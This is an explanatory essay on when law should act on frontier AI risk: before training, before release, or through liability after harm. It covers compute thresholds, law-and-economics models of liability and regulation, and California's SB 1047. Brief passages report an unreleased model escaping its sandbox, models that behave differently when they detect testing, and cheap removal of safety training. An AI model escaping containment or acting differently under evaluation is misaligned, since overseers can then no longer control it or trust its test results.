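# Regulating AI risk before a model is trained or after it does harm

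## The points at which law can act on an AI model

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is made in a training run, a computation that lasts months, can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and adjusts billions of numerical settings (the model's "weights") until the model performs well. Companies that train models at or near the highest level of general ability are called frontier developers. Governments worry that some of these models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, or could act harmfully without anyone intending it. A legislature that shares this worry has to choose when to act. It can require the developer to assess the danger before training starts or to test the finished model before outsiders get it, or it can step in only after someone is hurt, by making the developer pay for the harm.

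Preemptive regulation means rules that impose duties before any harm has occurred. Lawyers call this regulation *ex ante*. Reactive regulation, or regulation *ex post*, means rules that apply once harm or an incident has occurred, such as a lawsuit for damages or a product recall. The labels belong to particular duties, so one statute can easily contain both. (American lawyers also use "preemption" for a federal law that displaces state law, which is a separate matter.)

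### One model, from plan to modified copy

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives a rough timetable of how a frontier developer prepares to train a new flagship model. Much of it is inferred, because companies keep their methods private. Three to twelve months before training, the developer plans its chips and data centres and has an approximate size for the model. One to three months before, it settles the design and the amount of data. In the last two to six weeks, it trains small versions to check that the design works. It commits the machines to the training run between two weeks and a few days before the start.

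Before training starts, the developer knows much more about the run than about the model. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, listed what a company could tell a government at this stage: the dates, the amount of computation, whether the data include biological sequences, the security measures, and the level of ability it expects. The expected ability is a forecast from smaller or older models, while the other items are facts. Belfield argues that companies already have all of this information. The model cannot harm anyone yet, and a developer that cancels the run loses only what it spent on preparation.

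Training then takes two to six months in Erben and colleagues' timetable. It starts with pre-training on a huge body of data, followed by post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the score for each attempt guides further changes to its weights. The International AI Safety Report found that improvements increasingly come from post-training, according to the news site heise's article *AI Safety Report 2026*. The developer therefore learns what it has built gradually, by testing copies saved during training, and the model at the end of pre-training may be a poor guide to the released model.

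A developer can pause training partway through. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Its two stated reasons were an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a coming model might have critical hacking ability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the slowdown followed an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. People outside the company can therefore be exposed to a model well before its release.

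Testing comes next and overlaps with training. It is followed by internal use, meaning the developer's own use of a model it has not released. Companies use their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists AI research, engineering, generating training data and evaluating other models among the uses. A flaw in the model at this stage could therefore carry over into its successors.

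Internal use also reveals problems that tests miss. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited staff use of one model revealed new kinds of failure that its existing evaluations had not caught, and that OpenAI paused access. Some models can now tell a test from real use and behave differently in the two, according to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, carried by AAP, so a clean test result is weaker evidence than it used to be. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that a model can be stolen before release. The developer can still switch off its own copy at this point, but not one made from stolen weights.

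A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can host the model on its own computers and let customers send requests, in which case it can later restrict or withdraw the service. Or it can publish the weights, and then anybody with suitable hardware can keep a copy for good. Limited sharing can become publication. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted them on several websites. Release also brings the most new information about a model. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could greatly improve its performance.

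After that, outsiders go on changing the model. They fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data, and connect it to tools. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), reports that researchers have removed a model's safety training for as little as 200 dollars. Changes this cheap are hard to regulate. Under EU guidance, an outsider becomes the provider of a new model only after using more than a third of the original model's computation, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Lawyers report in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) that they have seen fine-tuning materially change a model's abilities with far less computation.

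Choosing when the law should act on a model involves a tradeoff between knowledge and options. At later stages, regulators know more about the model but have fewer ways to intervene.

### Where each legal tool fits

| Legal tool | When it applies | What the developer must do | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to government | Usually shortly before the run | Report that a large run is coming | Preemptive |
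| Assessment before training | Before the run starts | Write down what the model may be able to do and whether the run should go ahead | Preemptive |
| Approval rule | Before training, before release, or both | Wait until a regulator agrees | Preemptive |
| Assessment before release | Once the model is finished, before outsiders can use it | Test the model and judge its risks | Preemptive |
| Incident reporting | After something goes wrong, at any stage | Tell a regulator what happened | Reactive |
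| Recall | After a problem comes to light | Withdraw or restrict the model | Reactive |
| Liability | After harm | Pay the people harmed | Reactive |

A law can require a developer to assess a model's risks without requiring a regulator's approval, though people often confuse the two. If the law requires only an assessment, the developer writes it and then decides for itself whether to proceed, whereas an approval rule makes the developer wait for the regulator's decision.

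A notice requirement is lighter still. The EU's AI Act has one for the largest models, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate a training run's size before starting it and, if the estimate exceeds the legal threshold, to notify the Commission within two weeks. The notice mainly gives the estimate and explains how the developer reached it. Erben and colleagues concede that information from this stage may be of limited use for judging risk, because there is no trained model to examine. They still favour early notice because it gives the regulator time to prepare.

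Requiring assessment before release leaves a gap if "release" means public access, because a developer can use the model internally for months first. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of everything the public later sees, and warns that an unclear line between exempt research and regulated deployment can let working internal systems avoid regulation. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models all address internal use in some way.

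Reactive tools differ in when they take effect and how well they work. An incident report may follow a near miss, and it can help another company avoid the same mistake. Recall works on a hosted model but hardly at all on published weights. Liability comes last, though the prospect of paying damages may change what a developer does much earlier.

### Two questions about timing

Much of the public argument over "early" and "late" regulation confuses whether to pass a law before serious harm has been shown with whether the law's checks apply before harm occurs.

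A legislature can act before or after a disaster, and in either case its law can apply before a model is trained or only after it does harm. If an AI-assisted attack killed thousands of people, for example, the legislature might respond by requiring every frontier developer to assess each future training run in advance. A legislature could also act before any disaster but pass a purely reactive law, which only makes developers pay for catastrophes their models cause. California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, was early in both senses because it preceded any such disaster and would have imposed duties before training. That may be part of why the two questions became so tangled.

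Confusing when to legislate with whether the law should act before training or after harm leads people to use an argument about the first question to answer the second. "We don't yet understand these risks" is a reason, good or bad, to delay legislation, but it does not settle whether the eventual law should rely on assessments or on lawsuits. Ignorance bears on both questions, but a legislature has to foresee how a whole technology will develop, while a developer assessing its own training run has to foresee only one model and can examine its design, data and small test versions. Someone could sensibly want more evidence before legislating and still want the eventual law to require checks before training.

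### Compute thresholds

A rule that applies before training needs a trigger that someone can observe before training. Most proposals use the amount of computation, or "compute", because no one can observe at that point how dangerous the model will be. A compute threshold is the number of operations (single steps of arithmetic) above which a rule applies to a model.

The number of operations in a training run can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and the length of the run in seconds, then reducing the total to account for the time the chips stand idle. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, 20,000 such chips would take about half a year to perform 10^26 operations. The total can also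 be estimated from the size of the model and the quantity of data. The developer has to decide the inputs to either calculation before booking the machines, so the threshold can apply to a model that does not exist yet. A cloud company that rents out the chips could also check the estimate.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26.

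The amount of arithmetic used to train a model, called compute, is linked to danger through "scaling laws", the observed regularity that models trained with more compute make fewer errors on their training task. Fewer errors tend to go with greater ability, but each step from compute to danger is loose. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk. They want it used only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, with evaluations then determining which precautions the developer must take.

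Even as a filter, a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so more models cross any given threshold each year. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 because the current one would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Better algorithms also achieve the same ability with less compute, so capable models can fall below the threshold. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after pre-training can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a model can gain ability from extra computation when it is used, which training thresholds don't count.

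These defects are serious in a measure of danger, but they matter less when a regulator uses the threshold only to identify the few companies about to start the largest training runs, because those companies still have to buy or rent the chips.

### The 2023 proposals

The idea of assessing a training run in advance entered AI policy largely through two papers from 2023, both with authors from leading AI companies, universities and research institutes. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) called the first line of defence "responsible training". Before a large run, the developer would test its earlier models and small experimental ones for dangerous abilities, forecast what the planned model would do, and put the results into a "training risk assessment". It would test again at intervals during the run. If the results were bad enough, the developer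 should delay or pause training, and could then investigate the cause, change its methods or train a smaller model. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that in "mature governance regimes", going ahead with a risky run might require approval from an outside auditor or a regulator. They also acknowledged that some abilities appear only at larger scale, so tests on small models will miss them.

Anderljung and colleagues applied the idea to law a couple of months later. They discussed requiring government licences to release frontier models and possibly to develop them, because models can be stolen before release and internal use blurs the line between development and deployment. A development licence might require, among other things, risk assessments before a new training run. They were cautious, reserving licensing for the highest-risk activities and listing assessment before training among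 practices that were still "nascent". They also acknowledged that there was no rigorous way to predict whether a planned model would be dangerous. They cited a survey of 51 experts, 94% of whom agreed that leading labs should assess risks before training, but agreement on what companies should do does not amount to support for a legal duty.

At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily took up part of the idea, promising to assess risks "before and during training", but only "as appropriate". In September 2026 OpenAI went further, writing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. That check would come later than the one Shevlane and colleagues described, because reinforcement learning normally starts from a model that has already been pre-trained.

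## The economics of preventing harm or paying for it afterwards

A developer that expects to pay for any harm its model causes already has a reason to be careful. A law that applies before any harm occurs is therefore justified only if the threat of paying leads developers to take too little care. Economists have been looking for such failures since the 1970s, mostly with car accidents, polluting factories and nuclear power plants in mind.

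In the simplest case, liability alone leads a company to take the right amount of care. Suppose a company spends x on care, and an accident that does h dollars of harm happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The best x for society minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm it causes, so its own expected cost is also x + p(x)h, and it chooses the best x. Under the negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. If the courts require the right amount, the company takes exactly that much care, because taking less would cost it more. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) derives both results. They depend on the company knowing its own risks, having the money to pay, and facing a lawsuit when it does harm. A frontier developer may not fully meet any of these conditions.

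### Shavell's four factors

The standard comparison of liability with safety regulation comes from Steven Shavell, a Harvard professor of law and economics. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), he argued that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

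Shavell (1983) compares liability and regulation mathematically in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, leaving out the running costs of both. Under liability, a company with assets y chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}, where p(x) is the probability of harm, h is the size of that harm and q is the probability of being sued for it. The company ignores harm above y because it cannot lose more than it has, and the chance of escaping suit lowers its expected liability further. The regulator doesn't know how much harm each company could do, so it sets one standard for all of them based on the average potential harm. Low-risk companies then spend too much on care and high-risk companies too little. Regulation beats liability if q or y is low enough, or if the companies are similar enough that one standard suits them all.

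Shavell gave an example in which companies could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. The best single standard required each company to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone did better than this standard when companies had assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, and also when they had $70,000 and a 65% chance. The standard did better only when these fell to $60,000 and 50%. In this example, at least, companies can have a substantial chance of escaping suit and too few assets to pay for the worst harms before a uniform standard improves on liability.

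The person creating a risk usually knows more about it than a regulator does, which favours liability. Someone chopping down a tree in a backyard, for example, knows the odds of it hitting the neighbour's garage better than any regulator. But Shavell noted that regulators can know more when judging a risk takes medical, epidemiological or ecological expertise. He extended the model to include a component of the harm that only the regulator knows. When companies badly underestimate that component, regulation can work better than liability even if they could pay most of the damages. With frontier AI, the knowledge is probably split. The developer knows the AI system's design, data and small test models, while a government may know more about which biological information is dangerous or which networks are easy to attack. There may also be dangers that neither knows about, which would make both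 liability and regulation less effective.

The chance of escaping suit matters most where harm is hard to trace, takes years to appear, or is spread so thinly that no single victim would sue. Shavell's example is a lung cancer that might come from a workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. An attack planned with the help of several chatbots and a modified copy of a published model could be similarly hard to trace. Economists' theoretical remedy is to increase damages. If injurers pay only half the time, courts can make them pay double. In general, courts would set damages at (1/q)h, where h is the harm and q is the probability that the injurer is held liable. This fails when the harm already exceeds the injurer's assets, because higher damages then take nothing more from it.

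Running costs also favour liability, because courts and lawyers cost money only once someone has suffered harm, while a regulator checks companies whether or not anything goes wrong. But lawsuits are expensive, and Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Liability's advantage also shrinks when there are few companies to check, and only a handful train frontier models.

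Shavell concluded that the law broadly follows these factors, since societies mostly leave everyday accidents to lawsuits and directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. Frontier AI doesn't fit neatly into either group. It resembles a nuclear plant in that the developer might be unable to pay for the harm or might escape suit. It is closer to an everyday accident in that the developer usually understands the model better than a regulator does. Much of the disagreement about preemptive rules for AI is about which of these resemblances matters more.

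### Companies that cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" when it cannot pay what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. To that person, liability for $100,000 is no worse than liability for $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose no more than $100 million.

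The utility may therefore build a plant that it should not build, and may then spend too little on safety. The underspending is smaller under negligence than under strict liability, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing under negligence, while under strict liability care only makes a payment less likely. A company of moderate wealth may thus take proper care under negligence but too little under strict liability.

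Insurance could cover the full loss, but a company with few assets has little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. If the law makes insurance compulsory, companies take proper care when the insurer can observe their precautions and price them into the premium. When the insurer can't, companies may take less care than they would without insurance, because their own assets are no longer at stake. Shavell imagined a utility worth $200 million that must hold a $1 billion policy. It might cut back on inspections and staff training without the insurer noticing.

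An insurer covering a training run would have the same difficulty. Before the run, it would need to know what the model might do and how the developer plans to contain it. The insurer would in effect carry out a private risk assessment before training and charge a premium.

The law can also require a company to hold a minimum amount of assets before it starts, but this shuts out some companies that ought to be allowed in. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant could cause losses of several million dollars, but its expected loss is only $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who would be willing to pay the $100,000. Shavell (2005) warned again in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such requirements can keep out parties with low assets, which in AI would mean smaller developers. Other options are to extend liability to a parent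 company that has money and some control, or to threaten executives with prison.

Direct safety regulation doesn't depend on a company having enough assets to pay for the harm it causes, because the company must take the precaution before it may go ahead. But the regulator has to know what to require, and a company that has met the requirement still doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may run too many risky projects even if each one complies.

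The legal scholar Kolt makes a broader version of this argument about AI, saying that companies are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause and that competition pushes them to put performance ahead of safety. How much a given developer could pay is harder to estimate. Its stock-market value is a poor guide because a catastrophe that led to lawsuits would probably also destroy much of that value.

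### A worked example with ten training runs

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten developers each plan to train a model. Nine of the models would be harmless, but the tenth has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, an expected harm of $5 billion. A precaution costing $2 billion would cut the chance to 0.2% and the expected harm to $1 billion. Society would avoid $4 billion in expected harm, for a net gain of $2 billion.

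The developer of the dangerous model has 100 billion in assets. The precaution costs 2 billion and would reduce its expected liability from 1 billion to 0.2 billion, a saving of only 0.8 billion. The developer therefore skips the precaution, and would do so even if it knew exactly how dangerous the model was. Under strict liability, the precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least 250 billion in assets. Under negligence, 200 billion would be enough, because a developer that took the precaution would owe nothing.

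Compulsory insurance could fix this case. Full cover would cost $5 billion at a fair price, and an insurer that could verify the precaution would lower the premium to $1 billion. The developer would then save $4 billion in premiums by spending $2 billion on the precaution. But someone would have to be able to pay out up to $500 billion on the policy.

If the law instead requires everyone to take the precaution, the ten precautions cost 20 billion and still avoid only 4 billion of expected harm, a net loss of 16 billion.

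Now suppose each developer must first carry out an assessment costing 50 million dollars, and must take the precaution only if the assessment flags its run. The assessment flags the dangerous run with probability d and each safe run with probability f. Flagging the dangerous run is worth 2 billion, the 4 billion of avoided harm less the cost of the precaution. The ten assessments cost 0.5 billion between them. Each false alarm wastes 2 billion, and with nine safe runs the expected waste is 18f. In billions of dollars,

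net gain = 2d − 0.5 − 18f.

| Chance of flagging the dangerous run (d) | Chance of flagging each safe run (f) | Net gain, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 0% | 1.1 |
| 80% | 5% | 0.2 |
| 80% | 10% | −0.7 |
| 25% | 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | −8.5 |

If there are no false alarms, the assessment breaks even at a detection rate of d = 0.25, which means missing three out of four dangerous runs. It can tolerate far fewer false alarms. At d = 0.8, the rule breaks even when the false alarm rate f is about 6%. One extra percentage point of false alarms loses nine times as much as one extra point of detection gains, because there are nine safe runs for every dangerous one.

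The number of developers covered matters for the same reason. If the rule covered 30 developers and only one dangerous run, the assessments would cost 1.5 billion, and at d = 0.8 the rule would cost more than it saved once f passed about 0.2%. With 40 developers, even perfect assessments would only recover their cost. This favors a high compute threshold, as long as the dangerous run is still above it.

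Higher stakes, by contrast, justify accepting more false alarms. Kolt thinks cost-benefit analysis of AI rules should give worst cases extra weight. If society counted the harm double, avoiding it would be worth 8 billion, the formula would become 6d − 0.5 − 18f, and at d = 0.8 the rule would be worthwhile even with false alarms on almost a quarter of the safe runs. With still higher stakes, requiring the precaution of every developer can be better than using an unreliable assessment to decide who needs it. Suppose the precaution instead cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 2%. It would avoid 40 billion of expected harm, and imposing it on all ten developers would yield a net gain of 20 billion. An assessment with a 5% false-alarm rate would do better only if it caught the dangerous run more than about 56% of the time.

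The formula also assumes that the developer takes the precaution whenever the assessment flags a run as dangerous. If the law required only the assessment and left the decision to the developer, a developer with 100 billion in assets would compare the precaution's 2 billion cost with the 0.8 billion it could expect to save in damages, and go ahead without the precaution. The assessment would then have cost money and changed nothing, unless publicity, a regulator or fear of a worse verdict in court altered the developer's calculation.

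The precaution also does not settle whether the run should happen. It leaves 1 billion of expected harm, of which the developer would pay only 0.2 billion. With the precaution's 2 billion cost, the developer's total would be 2.2 billion, so it would go ahead with a run worth 2.5 billion to it, even though the full cost to society is 3 billion.

### Using liability and regulation together

The law routinely combines regulation and liability. A drug company, for example, has to test a medicine before selling it, and patients can sue afterwards. Economists long treated the two as substitutes and recommended whichever was cheaper to administer. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, justified using both on the grounds that companies often can't tell what a court will count as enough care. This uncertainty is a separate problem from companies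 going bankrupt or escaping suit.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen explain the mechanism in detail in an earlier version of the paper (1987). A company facing a negligence rule minimises C(x) + A(x)R(x), where C(x) is the cost of taking precaution level x, A(x) is the expected cost of accidents, and R(x) is the probability that a court will find x too low. More precaution lowers the company's expected liability both by reducing accidents and by making a court less likely to find the company negligent.

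If a company is almost sure how much care a court will require, a little more care makes liability very unlikely, so the company tends to take slightly too much. If it has only a vague idea, a little more care barely changes its odds in court, and it expects to escape paying for some accidents whatever it does, so it takes too little. Kolstad and colleagues gave car accidents as an example of a field where people can predict what care a court will demand. Frontier AI today looks more like their other example, genetic engineering in the 1980s, which was then a new technology, and nobody could say in advance what care a court would demand.

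A regulatory minimum corrects the shortfall. The company knows that no court will accept less than the minimum, so it stops counting on a lenient verdict and takes more care. It takes more care than the minimum requires because the court could still demand more, so the best minimum is below the level of care that society wants. If companies were already taking too much care, adding a minimum would make things worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the published paper, found a gap in the argument and closed it with one mild extra assumption.

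Shavell had reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In the numerical case above, when companies had $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, adding liability lowered the best standard from $86.12 to $70. The standard then made only the companies with the least potential for harm take more care than they otherwise would. When companies had $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, the best standard stayed at $86.12 and adding liability made no improvement.

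The second of these results is the one that matters for catastrophes. Light preemptive rules, with lawsuits to cover the rest, work for harms a developer could pay for, and people sometimes cite the case for using both tools in support of them. But if a developer with $100 billion in assets could cause $500 billion in harm, liability won't make it take the care that a lower standard leaves out, so the standard can't safely be lowered. Kolstad and colleagues themselves suggested that regulation alone may be right when a successful suit is out of the question, as with a new harm whose consequences are "unclear but suspected of being catastrophic".

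The opposite objection is that adding liability to regulation may do damage. Courts make mistakes, and the economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that the risk of a wrong verdict deters companies from innovations that would benefit everyone. They propose that the government gather some information in advance on how risky companies are and set standards accordingly. Complying would protect a company from lawsuits in some situations and only reduce its penalties in others. A preemptive rule of this kind can increase activity, an effect that neither side in the AI debate usually attributes to regulation.

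Their proposal conflicts with the Kolstad result, because a company that is protected from lawsuits once it has met the minimum standard has no reason to do more. Whether to grant that protection depends on how much the regulator knows. Protecting companies that comply sacrifices little safety if the regulator can write a standard that covers most of the useful precautions, but if only the developer can think of the best precautions, the protection removes its reason to look for them.

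### When waiting brings information

The analysis so far treats the odds of harm as fixed. With a new technology, people learn about the odds as they go, which is a reason to delay a decision or make one that can be undone. The better choice depends on where the information comes from and whether the harm can be stopped.

A second example, again with invented numbers, distinguishes the cases. A developer has a finished model that would bring society 3 billion dollars of benefit a year for ten years. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it would also do 20 billion dollars of harm a year. A year of public use would reveal the danger. The developer can release the model now or hold it back for a year and test it. If the developer releases the model by hosting it, it can withdraw the model once the danger is known, which it can't do after publishing the weights.

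| | Release now | Wait a year, and tests reveal the danger | Wait a year, and tests reveal nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 25.3 | 24.3 | 22.6 |
| Published weights | 10.0 | 24.3 | 9.0 |

The entries are expected net benefits in billions. With a hosted model, releasing now is best even if the tests would catch the danger, because the developer keeps a year of benefits, learns from that year of use, and can withdraw the model if necessary. With published weights, waiting is better by more than 14 billion, as long as the tests work. If only real use can reveal the danger, waiting is worse in both rows, because it postpones the benefits without revealing anything about the danger.

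So irreversibility alone does not justify waiting. It makes having information before acting more valuable, but waiting helps only if it produces that information.

Harm can be irreversible even if the model can be withdrawn. Suppose the dangerous model did 200 billion of harm in a single disaster during the first year, rather than 20 billion a year for ten years. Withdrawing the hosted model would then come too late, and releasing it at once would be worth only 7.3 billion, against 24.3 billion for a year of successful testing. The option to withdraw protects people from harm that builds up slowly, but not from a single large disaster that comes without warning.

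*Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) models a company that pays for experiments before deciding whether to adopt an activity. After adoption, the company keeps learning and withdraws the activity if enough bad news accumulates. The paper compares three ways of governing these choices: making the company liable for harm, giving a regulator the power to order withdrawal, and requiring authorisation in advance.

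The best rule in their model depends on how much an activity benefits people other than the company. If they benefit greatly, the law should remove liability, because a company that bears the harm but captures only part of the benefit will give up too easily. If they benefit little, liability usefully discourages excessive experimentation. Where the law requires authorisation, the standard should be lenient. This reasoning fits cases where the company keeps learning after approval and can stop. It applies poorly to published weights and even less well to sudden catastrophes.

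A regulator's power to revisit its decision can also deter worthwhile projects, because companies may fear a later reversal. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, studied a two-period case in which information about an activity's effects on others arrives only after it starts, when undoing it is costly. In a company merger, for example, a regulator learns how the merger affects prices by observing it, but separating the merged companies is expensive. They worked out when the regulator should commit never to re-evaluate. For AI, a sensible rule on later review would probably treat hosted models and published weights differently.

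In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled how quickly the sectors of an economy adopt a new technology that may turn out to be open to damaging misuse, with generative AI as their motivating case. Society learns about the risk over time, and some sectors that have adopted the technology may be unable to switch back. They found that adoption should be gradual and should typically speed up as time passes without a disaster. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly. Unregulated companies adopt inefficiently because they don't bear all the damage. Applying a uniform rule to every sector helps, but it is generally not enough to correct this.

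The argument for going slowly is strongest if people will learn more about the technology even without using it, for example because researchers are studying it in the laboratory. The argument is weaker if society learns mainly by using the technology, as in the last column of the table above. Both kinds of learning happen with AI. A middle course would be to use AI first in sectors where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, and to decide about other sectors based on the results.

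Regulation can also change which technologies people develop. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans modelled two competing technological paths, each with uncertain harms. In the model, an unregulated market concentrates too much research on the path that is ahead. Gans found that rules applied after harm, particularly liability, do better than advance restrictions in most scenarios, though the answer depends critically on how large the potential harm is compared with the benefits. This is a serious argument for waiting, but it is least persuasive when the harm could be several times larger than everything the developer owns, because the developer could not pay for most of the damage and would ignore that part when choosing a path.

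## How an assessment before training works

The example of ten training runs depends on a developer being able to examine a run before it starts and get an answer about whether the model would be dangerous. A law that requires such an assessment has to define what counts as an answer and what the developer must do if it doesn't know. The drafters of California's SB 1047 changed their minds about both between February 2024, when Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, and August, when the legislature passed it.

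### Ruling out a hazard before training

The first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, roughly ten times as many as the largest models of the time were believed to have used. It also covered models likely to perform about as well. Before training a covered model, the developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. The developer had to allow for a safety margin and for changes that people might make to the model later.

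A model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to cause enormous harm that would be much harder to cause without it. These harms were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes by a model acting on its own, and threats of similar severity. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

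A model can't be tested before it is trained, so the bill let developers compare it with another model. A developer could make the determination if its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than either a model that had already received one or a smaller model that plainly had no hazardous capabilities. By April, the California Legislature's amended text also required that the new model have no greater general capability than the one it was compared with. *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that, in principle, only the developers of the most powerful models would therefore have to argue for safety from scratch.

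A developer that couldn't rule out a hazardous capability could still train the model, but first it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and follow official guidance and industry best practice. It also had to write a safety and security protocol naming the tests it would run and the results that would count as safe. These duties lasted until the developer could rule out a hazardous capability, and it had to test the model for one when training ended.

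The strictest duty was to refrain from starting the run if there was still an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use the hazardous capabilities to cause one of the listed harms. This test was about the risk that remained once the safeguards were in place, whereas the earlier determination was about what the model might be able to do. A developer could therefore train a model that it expected to be dangerous, provided that it could contain the model well enough.

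Suppose three developers are planning training runs under this version. The first is training a slightly weaker copy of a model that another company has already cleared, so it certifies this and goes ahead. The second is training the largest model yet. It has no particular reason to expect a hazardous capability but can't rule one out, so it puts the safeguards in place and trains. The third has found that its small test models are already alarmingly good at helping to design pathogens, and its security is too weak to keep thieves out. It has to fix its security or change the model before it can start.

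Most frontier developers would have been in the second group. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the 20 March version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), concluded that most developers would probably be unable to make a positive determination before training. A regulator would have learned little from the determination about the most advanced runs, because nearly all of them would have got the same result. Its practical use was to release weaker models from the other duties, while the safeguards and the bar on training mattered more for frontier models.

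The analysis also records an objection from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supported the bill and wanted it to be stricter. The institute thought it would be extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing whether a model met the $500 million damage threshold. It would be harder still before training, when a developer would have to estimate the dollar damage from attacks by a model it had never run.

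Under SB 1047, the developer made the determination itself, certified it under penalty of perjury, and sent it with its reasons to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The office could issue guidance and advise the Attorney General on possible violations, but no version of the bill required developers to get approval before training a model.

### The rule for honest mistakes

A developer that swears to a forecast takes a legal risk, because the forecast may turn out wrong through nobody's fault. The bill as introduced did not address this risk. By March, it treated a developer that made a good-faith error about the determination as having complied if the developer reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had put the required safeguards in place.

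As the bill stood in early June, the protection did not cover a developer whose determination ignored reasonably foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its testing. A risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or a recognised standards or testing body, had identified it by the time of release. This is a sensible way to judge a forecast, because a court can establish what the developer could have known more easily than what it should have guessed.

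However, the bill required capability tests at the end of training only for models that had not received a positive determination. A developer that had wrongly cleared its model in advance might therefore never discover the mistake, or might discover it only after the 30 days had passed. The models most likely to go untested were those expected to be weaker than an existing model, and a developer would probably notice if one turned out to be much stronger. Even so, a better rule would have required a short test to check every forecast.

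### The exemption and why the Assembly removed it

An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill created a "perpetual catch-22" that made it impossible to train a frontier model. The coalition said a developer would have to test the model to make the determination, but couldn't train the model until it had made the determination.

The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the coalition had misread the bill. It said a developer had to assess whether it could make a positive determination, and if it could not, it could still train with safeguards. The committee was right about the text, but its reply did not mention the separate ban on training runs with unreasonable risk.

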